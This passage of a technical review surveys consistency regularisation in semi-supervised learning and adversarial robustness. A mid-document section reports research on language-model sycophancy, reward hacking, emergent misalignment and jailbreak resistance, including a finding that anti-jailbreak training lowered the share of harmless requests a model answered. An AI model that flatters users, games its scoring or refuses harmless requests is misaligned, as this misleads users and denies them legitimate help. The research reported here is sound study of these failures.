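SoftMatch is a variant of FixMatch that gives less weight to uncertain pseudo-labels instead of discarding them, and FineSSL is designed for foundation models. The first four semi-supervised methods beat fine-tuning on labels alone in only three of sixteen comparisons, all of them with CLIP. In three further tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on the labels before applying SoftMatch. Accuracy fell each time, including from 68.4% to 63.5% on the texture dataset.

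The averages combine very different results across tasks. On satellite images with two labels per class, all four methods beat training on the labels alone, with both foundation models and both types of fine-tuning. With DINOv2 and LoRA, FineSSL raised accuracy from 63.1% to 87.4%. On distance estimation with ten labels per class, the methods did worse than labels alone in fifteen of sixteen comparisons, and in the worst case SoftMatch lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 27.9%. A benchmark with more tasks like the satellite one would have favoured the semi-supervised methods. The tuning procedure also adds uncertainty, since the settings it chose were on average 2.6 points less accurate than the best available ones.

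Unlabelled images still helped when used for ensemble self-training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the labelled images, averaged their votes to give each unlabelled image a pseudo-label, and fine-tuned a fresh model on these pseudo-labels. This method had the highest average accuracy in all four columns. It uses no confidence threshold and no consistency penalty between augmented copies of an image. It relies on agreement between different models, which is closer to de Sa's 1993 idea than to the Π-model.

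### Language models and irrelevant cues

Consistency training is now also used on language models, which may change a correct answer when a prompt contains an irrelevant cue. For example, a model may answer a factual question correctly when asked directly but accept a wrong answer if the user seems to favour it. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats such cues as perturbations that the model should ignore, and tests two methods. The first, bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. It records the model's answer to a clean question, adds a cue such as "I like answer A", and fine-tunes the model to give the recorded answer to the altered prompt. As in FixMatch, the answer to the easier version is the target for the harder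 one, but here the model generates the targets before this training and they stay fixed.

The second method, activation consistency training, compares the model's internal activations instead of its answers. If h(p) stands for the activations on prompt p, the loss is the average of

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the words at the end that both prompts share, where h₀ comes from the original model. A preliminary experiment suggested that this would work. When Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model while it read the altered one, it resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time instead of 49%.

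They trained on questions from three datasets and tested on a fourth, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows how often a model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy on the same exam without suggestions.

| | Original model | Consistent answers | Consistent activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, avoids suggestion (%) | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ordinary accuracy (%) | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
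| Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoids suggestion (%) | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary accuracy (%) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The gain appears mainly on the altered questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose by one or two points for Gemma and fell by about as much for Gemini, so these results do not show a general reduction in error on them. The two methods also seem to work differently. In a smaller Gemma model, training for consistent answers moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while training for consistent activations hardly reduced the loss on answers. A model can thus give consistent answers without processing the two prompts alike.

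Irpan and colleagues applied the same methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. Training for consistent answers reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also reduced the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model answered, from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test. The researchers attribute part of this drop to how they selected the final model and expect mixing in harmless examples to help. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) mentions a further application, reducing drift in the persona a language model adopts.

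All of this assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data for this reason, and warn that training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026) tested that possibility in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both of the methods above. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that arises from training on a narrow set of bad examples. But sycophancy increased more often than it decreased under every method. It fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

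Some of these methods generate several answers and train on the one that scores highest on a measure such as the model's own confidence. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases bad behaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be bad. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user. The highest-scoring of three answers is then flattering with probability 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% if flattering answers always score highest, and 0.3³ ≈ 3% if they always score lowest.

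Selection explained only part of these changes. Much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment also occurred when Africa and Mani fine-tuned the models on their own answers without selecting among them, while selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove behaviour that changes easily with the prompt or the sampling, and to reinforce stable behaviour. The contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results could therefore come from the starting models. Irpan and colleagues' models already answered most clean questions correctly, whereas Africa and Mani had fine-tuned theirs on examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer, and those models went on to confirm incorrect answers too.

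## Is invariance itself what produces the gain?

A consistency penalty makes a network's output vary less, but it also trains each prediction towards an average of others, tends to make predictions more confident, and gives the network information about which changes to an image preserve its class. Any of these effects could lower test error. Researchers have looked for the effect of invariance itself by comparing trained networks and by changing one part of training at a time.

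### Networks that vary less are usually more accurate

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured the Jacobian norm of thousands of fully connected networks at test images. Except when studying augmentation, they kept only networks that classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly, so the generalisation gap was almost the same as the test error. Networks with a smaller norm tended to have a smaller gap on every dataset they compared.

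They also trained pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. Both the norm and the gap were smaller with true labels than with random ones, with augmentation than without it, and with small batches than with full-batch training. These comparisons show that the choices affect both quantities, but not that they reduce the gap by reducing the norm.

Part of the correlation comes from confidence. The norm concerns class probabilities, which barely move when a network is nearly certain. In an appendix, Novak and colleagues suppose that the network's scores, from which it computes the probabilities, are equally sensitive at every input. If the correct class has probability q and the other n − 1 classes share the rest equally, the norm is proportional to

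(1 − q) √(n²q² + n − 2) / (n − 1).

With ten classes, this is 0.32 at q = 0.5 and 0.011 at q = 0.99, about 28 times less. A network that is confidently right on more test images can therefore have a lower average norm even if its scores are no flatter. The Jacobian norm of the scores predicted test performance less well. Among individual test images, the largest norms mostly belonged to misclassified ones, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. This can happen when a network is certain of the wrong class.

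*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports that sensitivity to random input perturbations predicts the test loss of fully connected and convolutional networks even before training. An untrained network has learned nothing about the classes, so low sensitivity at that stage can only be a sign that the architecture will later learn well.

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited researchers to propose measures that predict how well trained networks generalise. The first runners-up, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), measured how networks respond to augmentation in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. They altered training images, for example by flipping, cropping or brightening them, and added a fixed penalty to a network's total whenever an alteration changed the predicted class. If the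 class stayed the same, they added only the change in its probability.

The competition scored each measure by how much it helped predict generalisation beyond what the networks' settings already predicted. This measure scored 41.8 on the public tasks, which used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 10.6 on the private ones. Aithal and colleagues had set the penalties by trial and error, which may explain part of the drop, although the private tasks may have been harder. They also tried virtual adversarial perturbations, but their best entry gave these no weight. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) uses a related measure, a network's accuracy under perturbations of increasing strength, which requires labels.

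The largest correlations come from Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, who compared 150 ImageNet classifiers on eight test sets. They rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or removed its colour, and scored the pair of predictions as

√(p·p′) if the predicted class stayed the same, and 0 otherwise,

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the predicted class before and after the change. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was above 0.84 for both transformations.

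This score also rises with a model's confidence. A model that always gives an image and its copy the same class, but with probability 0.3, scores only 0.3. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two lists of probabilities and is closer to what consistency penalties compare. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on the standard ImageNet validation set, meaning that more consistent models tended to be more accurate. On three test sets with other kinds of images, such as artistic renditions, the correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13. The divergence was therefore strongly correlated with accuracy on images like those in training, which are the ones that matter for generalisation error as defined here, but not under a change of distribution.

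High accuracy can also produce invariance, because a classifier that labels both an image and its rotated copy correctly gives them the same class. More training data or easier images can raise both accuracy and invariance, and the models pretrained on larger collections did tend to score higher on both. When Deng and colleagues tested single classifiers on many corrupted versions of ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and invariance across test sets exceeded 0.93 for the first three classifiers they examined. Each classifier's weights stayed the same, so differences in training cannot explain this correlation. They note that networks with built-in rotation invariance might not follow this pattern, which would help to separate invariance from general competence, but leave this question for later work.

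*Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* studies a different kind of stability. Its measure, local inconsistency, is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of the average over x of KL(f(x; θ) ‖ f(x; θ + δ)),

where θ stands for the network's weights. The perturbation δ changes the weights, while the inputs stay as they are. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between this measure and the generalisation gap was 0.51 for a six-layer network and 0.37 for a Wide ResNet. Ignoring ties, this means that the measure put about 76% and 68% of pairs of networks in the right order. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, did as well on the small network, at 0.52, but its correlation was −0.12 on the larger one. These results suggest that stable outputs go with good generalisation, but they are not evidence about invariance to changes in the image.

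### Augmentation already penalises variance

Interventions are better evidence than correlations, but the right comparison is with ordinary augmentation, which already discourages variation across copies. Let f be the output for a random copy of a labelled image, f̄ the average output over all copies, and y the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Write f − y as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − y) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because f − f̄ does, which leaves

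E‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + V, where V = E‖f − f̄‖².

So with squared loss, plain augmentation minimises the error of the averaged prediction plus the variance across copies. The expected Pi-model penalty is 2V, as shown earlier. Adding it with weight w gives

‖f̄ − y‖² + (1 + 2w)V

for a labelled image, and 2wV for an unlabelled one.

For example, suppose half the copies of an image give the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and half give (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the first class is correct, the squared errors are 0.14 and 0.42, which average 0.28. The mean output, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), has a squared error of 0.26, and V is the remaining 0.02. If the second class is correct, the average error is 0.88 and the mean output has an error of 0.86. V is still 0.02 because it does not depend on the label.

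Networks usually learn labels with the log loss instead, for which the relation is only approximate. If f_c is the probability of the correct class and f̄_c is its mean over augmentations, augmentation adds about Var(f_c)/(2f̄_c²) to the loss of the averaged prediction. It therefore penalises variation in the probability of the correct class, but not shifts in the remaining probability among the other classes.

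On labelled images, the explicit penalty mainly changes the weight of a term that augmentation already includes. Changing that weight may have little effect, because a network that fits every copy of every labelled image exactly makes both terms zero at any weight. On an unlabelled image, only the penalty keeps V small. If this account is right, the penalty should help a great deal when most images lack labels and very little when all have them.

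Tarvainen and Valpola's results on CIFAR-10, which Athiwaratkun and colleagues list for a 13-layer network, follow this pattern:

| Test error (%) | 1,000 labels | 2,000 | 4,000 | All 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 46.43 | 33.94 | 20.66 | 5.82 |
| Π-model | 27.36 | 18.02 | 13.20 | 6.06 |

The penalty removed between 36% and 47% of the errors when labels were scarce, and none when every image was labelled. Other tests with all the labels found small effects in either direction. Laine and Aila's Π-model did half a percentage point better than their baseline. With Shake-Shake, a stronger network, Athiwaratkun and colleagues measured 3.4% error for the Π-model, while an earlier paper had reported 2.86% for training on labels alone. When Yang and colleagues compared the penalty directly with augmentation on labelled CIFAR-100 images, the penalty did better only if its weight was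 well chosen.

These comparisons do not prove that lower variance causes the gain. Unlabelled images enter training only through the penalty, so any other effect of the penalty on them would produce the same pattern.

Averaging a trained network's predictions over many transformed copies of a test image also removes V from the network's squared error, much as in Elesedy and Zaidi's result. In Sokolić and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment using all the labels, this averaging gave about 70% of the improvement that their feature penalty gave. Much of the penalty's benefit in that setting could therefore be obtained by averaging after training.

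### A simulation with a known manifold

Nobody knows which directions lie on the data manifold for photographs. Ghosh and Thiery avoided this problem by using the artificial dataset described earlier, whose ten-dimensional manifold they constructed themselves. Each of its two classes follows a Gaussian distribution in the ten hidden coordinates, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The learner is a two-layer network.

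The Π-model did worse when the augmentation perturbed fewer of these coordinates. The noise size and penalty weight stayed the same, and the penalty favoured invariance in every run, so the difference came from how much of the manifold that invariance covered. Noise added directly to the 100 input dimensions would cover the manifold poorly, since on average only a tenth of its squared length would lie along the manifold's ten dimensions.

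The size of the noise also mattered. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 increases the standard deviation within a class from 1 to only 1.04. Noise of 1.0, which gave poor results, increases it to 1.41, so many noisy copies lie where real examples are rare. The penalty's weight made little difference within a wide range, although extreme values made training unstable or kept it from converging.

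Ghosh and Thiery also tried Mean Teacher on these data. For four averaging rates between 0.9 and 0.995, its final test loss matched the Π-model's, as their analysis for small learning rates predicts. They therefore suspect that Mean Teacher's reported advantage is statistically insignificant, comes from poor comparisons, or depends on something their analysis leaves out.

### Averaging along the training run

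Experiments on real images favour the last of these explanations. Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained both methods on CIFAR-10, and also averaged the Π-model's weights without using the average as a target:

| Test error (%) | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels | All 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π-model | 21.85 | 12.64 | 6.79 |
| Π-model, running average of weights | 21.70 | 12.52 | 6.66 |
| Mean Teacher | 18.78 | 11.41 | 5.98 |
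| Π-model with fast-SWA | 17.23 | 10.07 | 4.72 |
| Mean Teacher with fast-SWA | 15.58 | 9.05 | 4.73 |

Mean Teacher is about three points better with 1,000 labels, and this difference between the second and third rows is several times the standard deviations of both results. If averaging only improved the final network, the two rows would match, so using the average as the target must also improve what the network learns during training. The simulation, which used simple data and a small network, showed no sign of this benefit.

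Fast-SWA, the averaging method in the last two rows, exploits the fact that the gradient of the consistency penalty remains large late in training and the network keeps moving between solutions. Between epochs 170 and 180, the Π-model changed its predicted class for 7.1% of test images and Mean Teacher for 6.1%, compared with 3.9% for a network trained on labels alone. Predictions thus changed more between epochs with the penalty, even though it makes them more consistent across copies of an image. Many different networks can satisfy the penalty about equally well and still disagree on test images, so consistency alone does not determine the right predictions.

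When Athiwaratkun and colleagues averaged the weights of two such networks, the error was on average 1.2 points lower than the networks' individual errors. Averaging their predictions instead lowered it by 0.9 points. Fast-SWA averages many sets of weights, collected while the learning rate repeatedly falls and rises so that the network moves further between them. With Shake-Shake and 4,000 labels, it lowered the Π-model's error from 6.3% after 1,500 epochs to 5.0% after 3,500, but the error with fast-SWA was already 5.2% after 1,700.

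Averaging adds to the gain from consistency training but cannot account for most of it. At epoch 180, the 13-layer Π-model had an error of 12.64% with 4,000 labels and no averaging, about eight points below Tarvainen and Valpola's baseline trained on labels alone. Applying fast-SWA at that epoch reduced the error by only another 0.7 points. The larger reduction in the table came after 1,200 epochs. Averaging helped virtual adversarial training with entropy minimisation less, reducing its error only from 11.26% to 10.97%, perhaps because the networks at different points in its training differ less from one another.

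### Confident targets and knowledge about labels

The methods may instead work by making predictions on unlabelled images more confident. In Oliver and colleagues' comparison, pseudo-labels without a consistency penalty lowered the error less than the Π-model, which has no explicit term for confidence. Adding entropy minimisation to virtual adversarial training lowered the error only slightly further. Confident targets help, but on their own they help less than consistency. The two effects are hard to separate completely, since a network can also reduce its consistency penalty by becoming more confident.

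The choice of augmentations also gives the learner information about labels. Someone who shifts and mirrors photographs of animals already knows that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Ghosh and Thiery think these methods succeed mainly because of the quality and variety of the augmentation, and they describe designing it as a way of putting expert knowledge into training. UDA and FixMatch use stronger augmentation and have much lower errors, which fits this view.

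A penalty on changes to the weights is a partial test of whether invariance itself produces the gain, because it can be applied without knowing which image transformations preserve the class. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* applied such a penalty to labelled and unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. The table also includes sharpness-aware minimisation, an established method that seeks flat minima using only the labelled images.

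| Test error (%) | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 63.82 | 22.45 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 63.91 | 19.95 |
| Penalty on local inconsistency | 61.77 | 15.07 |
| FixMatch | 6.26 | 4.10 |
| FixMatch with the penalty | 5.30 | 3.88 |

With 4,000 labels, the penalty on local inconsistency removed a third of the errors, about the same share as virtual adversarial training in Oliver and colleagues' comparison, though on a different baseline. With 25 labels per class, the penalty removed only 3%, while FixMatch removed 90%. FixMatch also uses pseudo-labels, so augmentation does not account for all of its gain. But when labels were very scarce, stable outputs helped little without information about which images belong together.

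The penalty in virtual adversarial training can help without a list of label-preserving transformations. On MNIST it lowered the error of Miyato and colleagues' network even though that network could not use the arrangement of the pixels. The method assumes only that the class stays the same within a distance ε of each image. This is still an assumption about labels, though a much weaker one, and choosing ε well requires some labelled examples. All these methods use the penalty to apply such assumptions to unlabelled data, so the value of invariance depends on whether the assumptions are right.

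### The same class from different features

A network can make the same prediction for two versions of an image even if the features it computes before assigning a class are different, because its final layers can ignore some of the differences. For example, if the last layer computes class scores Wh from the features h, adding any vector d with Wd = 0 to h leaves the scores unchanged. The features can therefore encode an image's rotation without changing the predicted class.

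Fan, Kukleva and Schiele (2021), in *Revisiting Consistency Regularization for Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested whether it helps to preserve differences between the features of augmented copies. They used FixMatch-style pseudo-labels and added a second loss term that either pulls the features of the weakly and strongly augmented copies together or pushes them apart. They call pushing them apart equivariance, meaning that different copies keep distinct features, not that the features change in a predictable way.

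They compared three ways of measuring the difference between features on CIFAR-100, with four labels per class:

| Test error (%) | Features pulled together | Features pushed apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 46.98 | 45.52 |
| Euclidean distance | 48.74 | 46.22 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 47.48 | 46.46 |

Without the feature term, the error was 48.89%. Pulling features together reduced it, but pushing them apart reduced it more with every measure. Fan and colleagues suggest that pushing features apart preserves information about position and orientation, and that the classifier generalises better because it must recognise quite different features as the same class.

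They tested the first part of this explanation by training a linear classifier to detect from the features whether an image had been transformed in a given way. For rotation, the classifier's error was 15.05% when training had pushed features apart and 21.92% when it had pulled them together. For telling strongly augmented images from weakly augmented ones, the errors were 0.27% and 46.18%. An error of 46.18% is close to guessing, so pulling features together had removed nearly all the information a linear classifier could use for that task.

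The advantage in test error is less certain. All these runs used the same labelled images, and the difference between pushing and pulling with the cosine measure was only 1.46 points. Details of the feature term had effects of similar size. For example, applying it to every unlabelled image instead of only those with confident predictions raised the error from 45.52% to 46.94%. The advantage was only about half a point or less when both copies were weakly augmented or both strongly augmented.

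Even so, the experiment distinguishes invariance in the class predictions from invariance in the features. The class predictions for the two copies had to agree in every version, and training diverged when Fan and colleagues removed the term that enforced this. Agreement between the features was unnecessary, and the lowest error came from a network that kept the two copies' features different.

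## Does resistance to worst-case perturbations improve accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Training a classifier to withstand weak attacks sometimes improves its accuracy on ordinary images, but training for strong resistance usually lowers it. Virtual adversarial training reduced test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 even when every training image had a label. However, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports an error of 12.7% for an adversarially trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.8% after ordinary training. The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Changes this small hardly ever alter what a picture shows, so the argument for consistency implies that a classifier that ignores them should make fewer errors.

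Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation up to a given size. Researchers estimate it with attacks, algorithms that search for a perturbation that causes an error. An attack can miss such perturbations, so the estimate tends to be too high.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training image with the loss on its worst perturbed copy:

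average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y).

The early version found δ with a single gradient step. Later versions take several small steps and, after each one, bring any colour value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

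The natural error is the error on unaltered images. The boundary error is the probability that the classifier gets an image right but an allowed perturbation changes its answer. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, ordinary training gave a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 94.4%, while adversarial training gave 12.7% and 41.5%.

Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

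The second term penalises differences between the model's predictions for a clean image and for its attacked copy. It is nearly the same as the penalty in virtual adversarial training and also needs no labels. The main differences are that TRADES limits the change to each colour value instead of the total length of the perturbation, and that it searches for the worst copy in ten steps on CIFAR-10. Both methods start the search from a slightly displaced copy.

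A larger weight 1/λ increases robustness but reduces clean accuracy. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same change reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. With a wider network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy and 84.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% clean accuracy for the same network under ordinary training.

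### Many weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, because accurate classifiers may rely on many features that are each weakly correlated with the class, and an attacker can reverse those correlations. Their example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features follows a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

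With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak input matches the class only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by 0.06 moves the mean of this average to −0.03y, and its sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by about five points, however much data there is.

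Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

However, this attack gives the weak inputs exactly the distribution they have in the other class. The most probable label of the attacked input usually changes, but predictions are still scored against the original label. The consistency argument does not apply to such perturbations, so the example does not refute it.

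### Correct labels can still raise the error

Raghunathan and colleagues show that accuracy can fall even if every perturbed copy has the right label. Suppose the true output is θ*·x, with weights θ* = (1, 0, 1) and no noise. The learner sees one example, x = (0, 0, 1), whose output is 1. Many weight vectors fit this example, and the learner picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1).

If we add the perturbed copy x′ = (1, 1, 0), whose true output is also 1, the first two weights must add up to 1 to fit both examples. The shortest solution is then (½, ½, 1). The new model is right on both copies, whereas the old one returned 0 for x′. The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second is further from its true value of 0.

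The effect on new data depends on how much each input varies. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances λ₁ and λ₂, the expected squared error of either model is

λ₁(θ₁ − 1)² + λ₂θ₂².

Adding the copy reduces the error from 1 to 0.5 when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but increases it from 1 to 2.75 when λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10. Adding the copy increases the error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

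A consistency penalty that forces equal outputs for x and x′ has the same effect. It requires θ₁ + θ₂ = θ₃, and the labelled example fixes θ₃ at 1, so the minimum-norm solution is again (½, ½, 1). Enforcing the invariance nearly triples the error, even though the true function has this invariance and every label is correct.

The simple argument omits how a learner chooses among the models that satisfy an invariance. Here the learner chooses the one with the shortest weight vector, regardless of how much each input varies. This problem did not arise in the earlier regression example with fifty inputs because there were more examples than weights, so the data determined every weight. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear models, adding correctly labelled copies cannot raise the error if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, or if the originals and copies together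 determine all the weights.

Deep networks can also fit their training data in many ways, so something similar could happen with them. If so, the harm should shrink with more labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, with adversarial training helping when there were few images, especially on MNIST, and hurting with the full dataset. The false invariance in the regression example had the same effect. A theoretical study by Min, Chen and Karbasi, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, suggests that both trends can occur. Under weak attacks, the loss of accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then disappears, but it persists under attacks strong enough to change the true answer.

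### Separated classes and poor generalisation

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the standard image datasets do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. On SVHN, the smallest such distance is 0.094 after three faulty examples are removed.

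If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. It only has to choose the class nearest to the input, because a perturbed image is less than r from its original and more than r from every image of another class.

To use this classifier, a learner would need every possible image of each class. Yang and colleagues also measured the distances on finite samples, which they concede do not prove separation for the whole distribution. In thousands of dimensions, samples can be far apart even if the classes overlap. The result makes an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and accuracy less plausible on these datasets, but it does not show how to avoid one.

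Their experiments suggest that the obstacle is generalisation. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images, a generalisation gap of 16.3 points, compared with 6.2 for ordinary training. On attacked images, its accuracy was about 93% for the training set and 43.5% for the test set. Yet its output was about 16 times less sensitive to worst-case perturbations of the test images than that of the ordinarily trained network. Earlier studies had found that less sensitive networks tend to have smaller gaps, but that relationship reversed here, when training targeted worst-case sensitivity directly.

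Adding dropout narrowed the gaps. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of one version of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate robust network with dropout was still about seven points behind ordinary training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

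### Robust self-training

If too little data causes the loss, unlabelled images might reduce it. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proposed robust self-training, which has three steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets with a robust method such as TRADES.

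The first classifier only has to be accurate enough to supply good pseudo-labels, and need not be robust. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for two Gaussian classes, robust classification can require far more examples than ordinary classification. Carmon and colleagues later proved that, in the same model, the additional examples do not need labels.

In the example with three weights, unlabelled inputs can undo the increase in error because they provide estimates of the variances λ₁ and λ₂, which the shortest-vector rule does not use. The linear version of robust self-training requires the model to fit the labels and give equal outputs on perturbed copies. Among the models that do so, it selects the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the original model. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, it minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂² subject to θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, which gives the weights (0.91,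 0.09, 1). The error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the original model and 2.75 after simply adding the copy. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never raises the ordinary error in noiseless linear regression.

They also compared methods on CIFAR-10, using 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had selected from Tiny Images:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | Robust |
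|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training, with unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Consistency penalty alone on unlabelled images | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The improvement in clean accuracy came from the pseudo-labels. The method in the fifth row extends virtual adversarial training by penalising only inconsistency on the unlabelled images, and its clean accuracy was slightly below that of TRADES trained without unlabelled data. Robust self-training recovered a little over half of the accuracy that adversarial training and TRADES had lost. But ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4%, which was still 4.6 to 6.7 points higher than the robust versions.

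The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind and size of the perturbation. With smaller changes to the colour values, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training for every number of labels tested. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to a tenth of the image, training on the worst of ten random choices gave 95.0% clean accuracy without any unlabelled images, against 94.6% for ordinary training. Robust self-training raised this to 95.8%. Training for this kind of robustness may not have reduced clean accuracy because rotated and shifted photographs occur naturally.

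On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues found that adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised clean accuracy from 94.7% to 97.1% and robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels instead raised each by only another 0.4 points. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found a similar result on CIFAR-10. Starting from 4,000 labels, adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images.

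### Attacks that improve clean accuracy

Some of the loss may come from batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and variance over a minibatch. Xie, Tan and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, 2019) suspected that clean and attacked images have different feature statistics, so that a shared estimate suits neither. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image with the correct labels, but gives each kind its own normalisation layers. Both kinds share all other weights. After training, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

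On ImageNet, mixing attacked images into training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 73.5%, while AdvProp raised it to 77.1%. Separate normalisation mattered much less for EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, which reached 84.5% with ordinary training, 85.1% with plain mixing and 85.2% with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues attribute the success of plain mixing to the stronger network and to weaker attacks, which changed colour values by at most 4/255 instead of the 16/255 in earlier studies. The smallest EfficientNet did best with attacks of 1/255.

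These gains are in clean accuracy, so they do not show that a network can be strongly robust without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. AdvProp also requires much more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's performance drops severely when it is given only as much computation as ordinary training, and proposes a version that needs less.

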